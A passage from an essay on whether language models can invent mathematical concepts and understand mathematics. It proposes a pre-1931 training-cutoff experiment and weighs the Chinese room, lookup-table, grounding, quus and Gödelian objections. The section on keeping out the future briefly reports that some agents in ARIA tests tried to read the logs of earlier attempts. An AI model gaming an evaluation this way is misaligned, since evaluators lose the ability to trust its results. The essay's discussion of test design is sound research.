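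*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a system that creates definitions, conjectures and proofs in elementary number theory and finite fields. The system also learns a measure of which concepts are worth developing. The learned measures led to significantly better discovery of concepts than measures written by hand.

*PatternMiner* (2026) comes closer to current research. Its language-model agents train small models on mathematical data, look for patterns in what those models have learned, and turn the patterns into conjectures. People gave it five starting problems from a well-known survey of algebraic combinatorics, and it formulated and proved new conjectures related to four of them. The agents often changed the question, revised a conjecture after finding a counterexample, or restricted a hard problem to easier cases. They modestly changed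 the list of questions, something the objection says only people can do.

### Good questions and good definitions

A model can easily produce a new question, but producing one worth answering is harder. In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) generated 665 problems in differential geometry by having one GPT-5-series model propose them and another criticize them. Human reviewers found that many were unknown to experts and had research value. Two of the problems concern exotic spheres, which are equivalent to ordinary spheres under continuous stretching but not under the smooth changes of shape that calculus requires. Chen and Jiang knew of no one who had studied either problem.

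They also call the problems "not so exciting" and note that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture. Almost no problem posed by people meets that standard either. A better comparison would mix the models' problems with ones from recent papers and have experts rate them without knowing the source. People also helped choose the problems by listing 200 research topics and describing in the prompt what makes a problem good.

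There is little evidence on other models. In *GAUSS*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a small set of test problems and rated GPT-5 strong at posing novel problems but weak at generalizing. When Jenne and colleagues had models attempt 200 random conjectures, the models seldom introduced new definitions, but their task was to settle the conjectures.

Definitions can matter more than the proofs that depend on them. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem that took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was suspecting that something like it should be true and finding the concepts to express it. One of those definitions later helped him solve a well-known problem, which made his reputation. Bessis complains that mathematicians reward theorems and give definitions "zero points". Reinforcement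 learning on correct answers has the same bias, since a good definition earns a reward only if it helps the model reach a correct answer.

Researchers have proposed several ways to classify mathematical creativity. Chen and Jiang put new concepts at the top, above new methods and new objects such as counterexamples. Gangloff distinguishes four sources of new mathematics and, for most of them, separates a part that current models can manage from a part they can't:

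| Source | Historical example | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalizing a practice | Turing's machine, based on a clerk calculating by fixed rules | Judging a proposed formalization by its results | Choosing which practice to formalize |
| Borrowing from science | Entropy, taken from physics into the study of abstract systems | Perhaps, for models that can experiment on a simulated world | The same task for current models |
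| Solving a problem | Galois's use of groups | Finding an example or counterexample | Inventing a new kind of object |
| Connecting distant fields | Links between algebraic and geometric measurements of knots | Noticing a correlation | Building a theory that explains it |

Gangloff thinks that skill at one of these probably doesn't transfer to the others, so a single score for mathematical ability would be misleading. That fits the uneven abilities found throughout research on language models. The claim that some tasks are out of reach has much weaker support. It rests mainly on the observation that when AI systems chose what to look for, almost all their best-known results were examples or constructions. Gangloff also cites the "bag of heuristics" found in small models' arithmetic, but later work showed that such heuristics can combine into a general procedure.

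In a related argument about physics, *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) claims that models can generalize from data and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for the leap to a new explanatory hypothesis, such as the one behind Einstein's general relativity.

Gangloff calls the claim about mathematics a bet. A model would win it by proposing a new category of object that later proves fruitful. Claude's chains of theta lifts might be one, but Gangloff expects a real new concept to be short and to lead to further results, and it can take years to see whether those results come. Old concepts allow a quicker test because we already know which ones proved useful.

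### An experiment with a cut-off date

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this by training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (*DeepMind CEO*, The Asia Business Daily). Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1911 wouldn't work, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

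Several groups have trained models from scratch on old text. A table in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists models with cut-off years from 1875 to 1930. The largest is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931 and describe it in *Introducing talkie* (2026). Shown some example programs in Python, a language created decades later, talkie wrote a few very simple ones. In one case it changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

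Levine and colleagues mention Turing's 1936 paper as something such a model might rediscover. This would be a good mathematical test for a model whose training data ends at the end of 1930. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a procedure that could decide whether any given statement of logic is valid. Turing showed that there isn't one. To do so, he had to define "procedure", so he described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols according to a finite list of rules.

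The cut-off would leave the model with the question and the main technique, Georg Cantor's diagonal argument of 1891. It would exclude Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper, which strongly influenced the work that followed, so researchers could run a second version that includes it.

A successful model would have to define "procedure" precisely, but its definition could differ from Turing's. Alonzo Church and Emil Post published definitions in 1936 that looked very different but turned out to be equivalent. Experts could therefore check the model's definition by trying to prove that it covers the same calculations as Turing's, however strange its wording.

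One tempting definition is too narrow. Suppose the model allows only procedures that always stop and give a whole number, and that it can list them by a fixed rule as $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$ Then consider

$$g(n) = f_n(n) + 1.$$

Anyone can calculate $g$ by following rules, but it differs from $f_1$ at 1, from $f_2$ at 2, and so on, so it isn't in the list. A model that understood the problem should notice this and allow procedures that may run forever. Some values $f_n(n)$ then don't exist, and the diagonal argument proves something new. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether another one will stop. We could then redefine $g(n)$ as $f_n(n) + 1$ when $f_n$ stops on $n$, and as 0 when it doesn't. This $g$ would be a procedure missing from a list of all procedures, which is impossible. So no procedure can always determine whether another will stop. To answer Hilbert and Ackermann's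 question, the model would still have to express how procedures work as statements of logic.

Researchers could give different copies of the model different amounts of help:

| What the model receives | What success would show |
|---|---|
| Turing's definition and some problems about it | It can learn a new concept from a definition |
| The 1928 question and advice to define "procedure" | It can construct a concept when told that it needs one |
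| The 1928 question alone | It can also recognize that a concept is missing |
| Only the mathematics of 1930 and a request for an important question | It can also find a question that leads to the concept |

Success in the third row would refute Gangloff's claim about what models can't do, and success in the fourth would answer most of the objection from human-defined problems. For comparison, researchers should give the same tasks to a model of equal size trained on modern text, like the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues built for talkie. If the twin can't complete the proof even though its training text covers Turing machines, the older model's failure isn't evidence about its ability to discover concepts.

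### Keeping out the future

Later knowledge can get into the training text in several ways. Libraries misdate documents, and editors add modern introductions and footnotes to old books. Despite a filter, talkie learned about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also found that modern AI systems for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts. Older transcription software avoids this but makes so many errors that training on its output is only 30% as efficient as training on human-transcribed text. Simple automatic cleaning raises that figure to about 70%.

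Further training is another risk. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. A mathematical test would need practice problems from before 1931, and it couldn't let the model use Python or Lean, because both are built on ideas the model is supposed to discover. A checker for the logic in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913) would be safer, as long as the model received only a pass or fail for each proof.

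The prompt can also give away the answer. Asking for a proof that no procedure exists already reveals half of Turing's result, and words such as "algorithm" and "program" carry modern associations. Researchers would also have to keep their notes away from the model. In other tests of whether agents could discover hidden rules, ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, found that some agents tried to read the logs of earlier attempts.

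The people judging the results also have the advantage of knowing what to look for. If a model writes a million pages, somebody who has read Turing might find a promising definition in them that the model never developed. The model should therefore choose a few answers to submit before anyone sees the rest.

Even in a perfectly clean experiment, success would be much stronger evidence that models can invent concepts than failure would be that they can't. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which was far from able to do research mathematics. If such a model failed, we would learn little about the best models of 2026.

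Researchers could test a much larger, stronger model by training it on modern data with one recent concept removed. They could choose sofic groups, which mathematicians introduced only around 2000. They would remove every text that defines or uses sofic groups, train the model on the rest, and then give it the problem that first led mathematicians to the concept. The filter would also have to catch papers that use the same idea under another name.

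## Could a system pass every test and still not understand?

Some philosophers would deny that a model understood mathematics even if it counted without error, used new definitions as easily as familiar ones, explained its own proofs and invented concepts that mathematicians went on to use. They think behaviour can never be enough for understanding. Their arguments show that correct answers don't guarantee understanding, but not that language models lack it. Several of these arguments are also weaker for pure mathematics than for other subjects.

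### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the symbols only by their shapes. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in. Without his knowing it, the incoming symbols are stories and questions about them, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument has four steps:

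1. The man in the room runs a program that answers questions in Chinese.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.
4. So running the right program isn't enough.

The man in Searle's Chinese room might hand out a correct proof, in a notation he has never learned, that no three of the four rotations of a square form a group, without knowing that the proof is about squares. Searle himself holds that a computer that prints "4" when given "2 plus 2 equals" has no idea that "4" means 4.

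Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine. But he denies that running the right program is enough to produce understanding, whatever it runs on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates two conclusions. The narrow one is that a programmed computer may appear to understand language without really doing so. The broader one is that human minds are not computational systems. The narrow conclusion is enough to cast doubt on whether language models understand.

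The best-known answer, the systems reply, rejects step 3. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the symbols and his scratch paper, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle responds that if the man memorized everything and left the room, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The computer scientist John McCarthy answered this in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy argues that Jekyll does, if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. Searle had considered a reply of this kind and found it absurd. In his view, the part of the man that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese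 part knows only that one squiggle follows another.

That response assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the Chinese process has any grasp of hamburgers. It also relies on our imagining that the man can survey what he is doing. To run a language model with 100 billion parameters by hand, he would need roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one per second, without sleep, each token would take him more than 6,000 years. He would see about as much of the proof as someone who watched a mathematician's neurons fire one at a time, so his ignorance is a poor guide to what the whole process can do.

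But the systems reply shows only that Searle's argument doesn't rule out understanding in the whole system. It gives no reason to think that the system does understand, and Searle is right to object when defenders of the reply treat good answers as proof that it does.

He also points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, so a simulation of understanding need not be understanding. Mathematics seems different because a simulated calculation gives a real sum, and a simulated proof that passes every check is a real proof. He can accept this and still deny that anything understood the proof, since a printing press also produces real proofs.

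The Chinese room refutes the idea that giving the right outputs is, by definition, understanding mathematics, but it doesn't show that no program could understand. Research on circuits couldn't change the minds of people who accept the argument, because Searle denies that even a program that copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand. By that standard, a circuit for addition is only another part of the program, so finding one wouldn't show that the model understands addition.

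### Block's lookup table

A year later, Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine with a far simpler program. A large team writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's contributions make sense. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the questioner responds, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. If the team has done its job, the machine will give a sensible reply to anything, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

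Block compares it to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of the play belongs to the grandmasters. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. His argument rules out one way of producing answers, but it doesn't require machines to work as people do. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds processed information very differently from ours.

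Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible. It doesn't matter if nobody could build it because an hour's conversation could go in $10^{1500}$ ways, which he estimates is more than the number of particles in the universe. If intelligence were simply the capacity to give sensible replies, even an imaginary machine with that capacity would have to be intelligent.

This is a good answer to someone who is defining intelligence. It is much less helpful to someone who wants to know how a particular model works, because an actual model has to fit inside an actual computer. Addition shows how much difference this makes. There are $9 \times 10^9$ ten-digit numbers, so the number of ordered pairs is

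$$(9 \times 10^9)^2 = 8.1 \times 10^{19}.$$

A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits of storage. The sum of two ten-digit numbers takes about 34 bits to record. Even if the model stored nothing else, it would have room for fewer than 500 billion answers, enough for about one in every 170 million pairs. Treating $a + b$ and $b + a$ as one entry would only double that fraction.

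A short test can therefore rule out such a table. Even an impossibly large table that held half of all the pairs would have about a one-in-a-million chance of containing all of 20 randomly chosen pairs. The best models of 2026 solved every addition problem shorter than 300 digits in Mohsenvand's test, so they can't have been looking up whole sums.

A model could still use a small table and a rule for applying it. The school method of addition, for example, needs only 200 entries for numbers of any length, two for each pair of digits, one with a carry and one without. A model could also combine rough methods to pick out the right answer.

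A model could also have a method that works for almost all pairs of numbers but fails on a rare kind. Suppose a model adding ten-digit numbers made mistakes only when a carry started in the last column and ran through the other nine because the digits in each of them added up to 9. That happens for about one random pair in two billion, so a random test would almost never reveal the fault. Researchers have to choose such cases deliberately.

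Ruling out a lookup table doesn't show that a model understands addition, since a pocket calculator doesn't look up ten-digit sums either. Block thinks his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. This richness may have something to do with learning and abstract principles of problem-solving, but he admits he can't say exactly what it is.

A lookup table is a less plausible explanation for research mathematics than for addition. Whoever writes the table has to think of everything the machine will print, and nobody had thought of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found in 2026. Millière and Buckner reach the same conclusion about language models in general. Models memorize some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in the training data.

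Block's machine doesn't refute the ability account of understanding if abilities have parts, as Avigad holds. The ability to add, for example, includes the abilities to add single digits and keep track of place value. The machine has neither, only a list of correct answers, and it can't answer anything that isn't on the list. Block concedes that people probably have an unlimited capacity, if we set aside death, boredom and finite memory, and that his machine doesn't. He adds that nobody can describe this capacity without talking about what goes on inside a person, which is what he set out to show.

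His argument therefore succeeds against any purely behavioural definition of understanding, and it supports the criteria that refer to a model's inner organization. It gives little reason to doubt that actual models understand, because evidence can show that they don't work like his machine.

### Coconuts and numbers

Another way to answer the Chinese room is to give the computer a camera and a robot body, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle replies that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. Many people still think a text-only system needs such a connection to understand. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

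In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually takes one person's place. It manages small talk well. Then the other person invents a catapult for coconuts and sends a message to discuss how to build it. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't know what the message means or give useful advice.

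Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" to complete. It failed, and they argued that any model trained purely on text would fail too. That prediction was wrong. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiment, GPT-J, which also learned only by predicting text, got 80.5% of sums of numbers up to 99 right. Bender and Koller could still say that the numerals mean nothing to GPT-J. But if its success doesn't count against their view, GPT-2's failure can't have been evidence for it.

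Even for coconuts, the lack of direct contact may not be decisive. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a text-only model has an indirect causal connection to the things people write about. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text changes the model. A representation also need not be caused by what it represents. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. They also note that the objection doesn't apply to models that receive images. But they have no firm view about what the octopus can represent, since that depends on details of its internal states that the story leaves out.

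Goldstein and Levinstein observe that different sets of things could stand in the same relations to one another, so a network of relations can't by itself determine which things a word refers to. Somebody who knew how "coconut" was related to every other word might still not know which objects were coconuts. This objection is weaker for mathematics, because mathematicians often care only about structure.

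Set theorists can define the number 3 as a set with one member, {{{∅}}}, or as a set with three, {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}, where ∅ is the empty set. If they define the other whole numbers in the same style, both versions obey all the laws of arithmetic. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1965 that nothing could make one of these sets the real 3. The number's position among the others is what matters, and you can understand 3 without choosing between the two sets.

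This is even clearer with groups. Anything with the same multiplication table as the four rotations of a square is the same group, so a model has no further object to encounter in order to understand it.

Sometimes even a complete description of a mathematical structure doesn't settle which element a name refers to. If we swap $i$ and $-i$ everywhere, every correct calculation stays correct, so a model couldn't learn from any amount of text which of the two square roots of −1 is "really" $i$. No mathematician could identify the right one either. Swapping clockwise and anticlockwise also leaves the table of rotations unchanged, but there is a fact about which way a clock's hands turn. Text can explain that fact only by using other directional words, such as "left" and "right", which raise the same problem. A text-only model could therefore understand the group of rotations completely without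 knowing which way to turn a square.

A system that could never apply "three" to anything would arguably be missing part of the concept, because numbers are not just positions in a structure but also what we use to count things. Language models can meet this requirement without a body, since the sequence "a, a, a" contains three items and the model receives them directly. Models have trouble when section signs replace the commas, but this shows only that their connection between numbers and things is unreliable.

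Millière and Buckner discuss a theory that suits mathematics particularly well, in which a concept's meaning is its role in reasoning, i.e. what follows from it and what it follows from. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used this theory in 2022 to defend language models, pointing out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. The theory has well-known problems. For example, if every connection contributes to meaning, changing one belief could change the meaning of every word. It is also unclear whether a model that has learned which words tend to occur together has also learned what follows from what.

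In mathematics, researchers can give a model a new definition and test whether it can derive the consequences. If it can, the grounding objection has very little force for groups or whole numbers. It still has some force for applied mathematics, where a model has to connect an equation with a physical object such as a bridge.

### Plus and quus

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, described a strange problem about addition. Suppose you have never added any number as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, quus, which Kripke defines as

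$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57, \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If so, the answer that fits what you have always meant is 5. Every sum you have done agrees with both operations, so your past answers can't refute the sceptic. Saying that you learned to add by counting two heaps together doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Nor does appealing to how you are disposed to answer, because you are disposed to make some mistakes, and your dispositions don't cover numbers too long to read in a lifetime.

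Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, use a version of this problem against proofs written by language models:

1. A model learns from a finite number of examples.
2. Any finite set of examples fits many different patterns.
3. So a model may have picked up a pattern that agrees with ours in every case we have checked and differs in the next.
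4. So however reliable a model has been, its word can't give us the kind of justification that mathematics requires.

The difference could be very hard to find. A model might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5. Tanswell and Berg compare a reliable model to the Miller–Rabin test, a procedure that can make us as confident as we like that a number is prime without proving it. They don't assume that models follow rules. A random-number generator might by chance print 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, which fits the rule "add 2", although the generator isn't following it.

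Tanswell and Berg present their argument as a doubt about language models in particular, not about mathematical knowledge in general. One could object that it applies equally to people, since a mathematician also learned addition from a finite number of sums, and nobody has checked what she would do on line 1,389. Tanswell and Berg answer that people have a similar biology and culture, and that long experience shows such deviations are rare and easy to correct. Language models have neither this shared background nor such a good record.

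Some evidence supports this doubt. The Qwen model could count lists of 10 items but hardly ever lists of 11, which nobody would have predicted from experience with people. It was a little like a person who turned out to mean quus by "plus".

But this answer makes the question one of evidence and degree. If a long record of agreement helps to justify trusting people, it should also help to justify trusting models, even if we have less reason to trust models at the start. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that no amount of reliability would be enough. Models also share more of our mathematical background than Tanswell and Berg allow, because models learn from the record of how people use these concepts, and training then rewards them for answers that people accept as correct.

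Examining a system's mechanism can provide evidence that its answers can't. Mohsenvand proves that a system could pass any finite set of sums and still fail on a longer one, which is Kripke's point. But Mohsenvand's proof about the table of single steps covers numbers of any length, so that system can't switch from addition to quus at some large number.

Kripke anticipated an appeal to machines, however. A real machine can break down, and we need to know what it is supposed to compute before we can call an unexpected answer a breakdown. The designers' intentions determine this for a calculator, but it is less clear what determines it for a language model.

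Another response is to check the proofs instead of trusting the model. Tanswell and Berg argue that people are bad at spotting rare errors, especially in text that sounds authoritative and can go wrong at any point. They also doubt that a language model can be trusted to translate an ordinary proof into a formal one. If a proof checker rejects the translation, the mistake may be in the translation rather than the proof.

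These are real difficulties, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids the second one. Alpöge released it as Lean code, which the Lean community certified in November 2026, and it proves the hypothesis as Mathlib states it. If Claude had a deviant concept of a prime number, a step that depended on it would not follow from Mathlib's definitions, and Lean would reject it. We can therefore be sure of the theorem even if we don't know what Claude means by "prime".

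The quus argument applies to people as well as models, so it doesn't show that they differ in understanding. But it gives researchers a good reason to test models well outside the range of their training, where they would be most likely to detect a deviant rule.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that for any computer program, there is a truth that human mathematicians can recognize and the program can't. If they are right, no program could pass every test.

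They rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Suppose $F$ is a formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G$ about whole numbers that is true exactly when $F$ doesn't prove $G$. If $F$ is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it can't prove $G$, and so $G$ is true. The argument then runs:

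1. Suppose a program could list exactly the truths of arithmetic that a human mathematician can establish. Call the corresponding formal system $F$.
2. If $F$ is consistent, it can't prove its own sentence $G$.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G$ is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish a truth that isn't on the list, which contradicts step 1.

The standard objection is to step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ can prove that much as well:

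$$F \vdash \text{Con}(F) \rightarrow G, \qquad \text{but if } F \text{ is consistent, } F \nvdash \text{Con}(F).$$

Here $\vdash$ means "proves", $\nvdash$ means "doesn't prove", and $\text{Con}(F)$ is the statement that $F$ is consistent. To do better than $F$, the mathematician would have to know that $F$ is consistent. But $F$ is supposed to capture everything she can establish about arithmetic, so she would have to know that her own reasoning could never lead to a contradiction. People have been wrong about this. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction. She might not even recognize $F$ as a description of her own reasoning, since it could be an enormous program with no obvious connection to how she thinks.

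Penrose replied that he was concerned only with what mathematicians can establish beyond doubt, after they have corrected their mistakes. But a defender of his argument still has to show that this idealized reasoning is consistent, and that we can know it is. Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it.

The argument from Gödel's theorem would be difficult to apply to a language model. A model's statements include falsehoods and contradictions, so they don't form a consistent system to which the theorem applies. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1947 when he said that the theorem limits machines that never make mistakes, which we don't expect of intelligent people. If we count only the statements that a model would stand by after careful checking, we are as unsure of their consistency as we are with people's. A model can also add the assumption that a system is consistent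 and prove its Gödel sentence $G$ from there, as mathematicians do when they reach the system's limits.

### Does understanding need experience?

Understanding a proof seems to involve a distinctive experience. The philosopher Galen Strawson gives the example of two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom speaks the language. They hear the same sounds but have different experiences. A reader who suddenly sees why norms multiply in the Gaussian integers might report a similar difference between before and after. If understanding requires such an experience, a system that has no experiences can't understand mathematics, however well it reasons.

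But people can have the feeling of understanding without the ability, or the reverse. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people thought they understood how everyday devices such as zips worked until they had to explain them. Poincaré wrote that the solution to a problem came to him as he stepped onto a bus, and that he felt completely certain of it. He checked it later and it was right, but he also wrote that such feelings had sometimes deceived him. And a mathematician who is asleep still understands group theory. Understanding therefore can't be the same thing as a feeling someone has at the time.

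A more defensible view is that a being must be capable of conscious experience to understand anything, but needn't be having the relevant experience at the time. Searle later defended a view of this kind. The sleeping mathematician is no counterexample, because she can wake up and think about groups consciously. Other human cases can't provide one either, because everyone whose understanding we have studied has been conscious at some time.

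But the same fact makes the view hard to support. Nobody has compared conscious mathematicians with unconscious ones to find out what consciousness contributes. When we say that someone understands a theorem, we usually want to explain why she can apply it, adapt it and see where it fails. Experience may be necessary for these abilities, in which case a system without it would fail the tests. But if such a system could pass them all, we would not need experience to explain its success. We could still reserve the word "understanding" for conscious beings, and this would mark a difference that matters for other reasons, such as how we ought to treat them. No mathematical test could then show that a model understands, because we would first have to know whether it was conscious.

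There is no agreed way to find out whether a system that passes every test also understands. A model's reports about itself are weak evidence because it has learned from people's descriptions of their experiences. Claude had similarly learned to describe carrying the one in addition without having done it.

### Which arguments could evidence touch?

Evidence could bear on part of Searle's position. He regards it as an empirical question whether something other than a brain could produce understanding, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. If neuroscientists discovered which property of neurons produces understanding, researchers could look for the same property in a computer's hardware. But he has already ruled out the program as the source of understanding, so he would not accept any discovery about a model's computations as evidence that it understands.

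Evidence could bear on the other arguments more directly, though never on the whole of any of them:

| Argument | What evidence could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Which physical processes produce understanding in brains | Whether a program could be enough without them |
| Lookup table | Whether a model has stored its answers or computes them | Whether a general method amounts to understanding |
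| Grounding | Whether a model can apply its symbols to new things, such as tokens, pictures or objects | Whether this makes the symbols mean anything to the model |
| Quus | Where a model departs from addition, and the range over which its mechanism is correct | What it means by "plus" beyond that range |
| Gödel's theorem | That a proposed model of human reasoning is inconsistent, if someone derives a contradiction from it | Whether it is consistent, if nobody does |
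| Experience | Whether a model has features that accompany consciousness in people | Whether those features are enough for consciousness in a machine |
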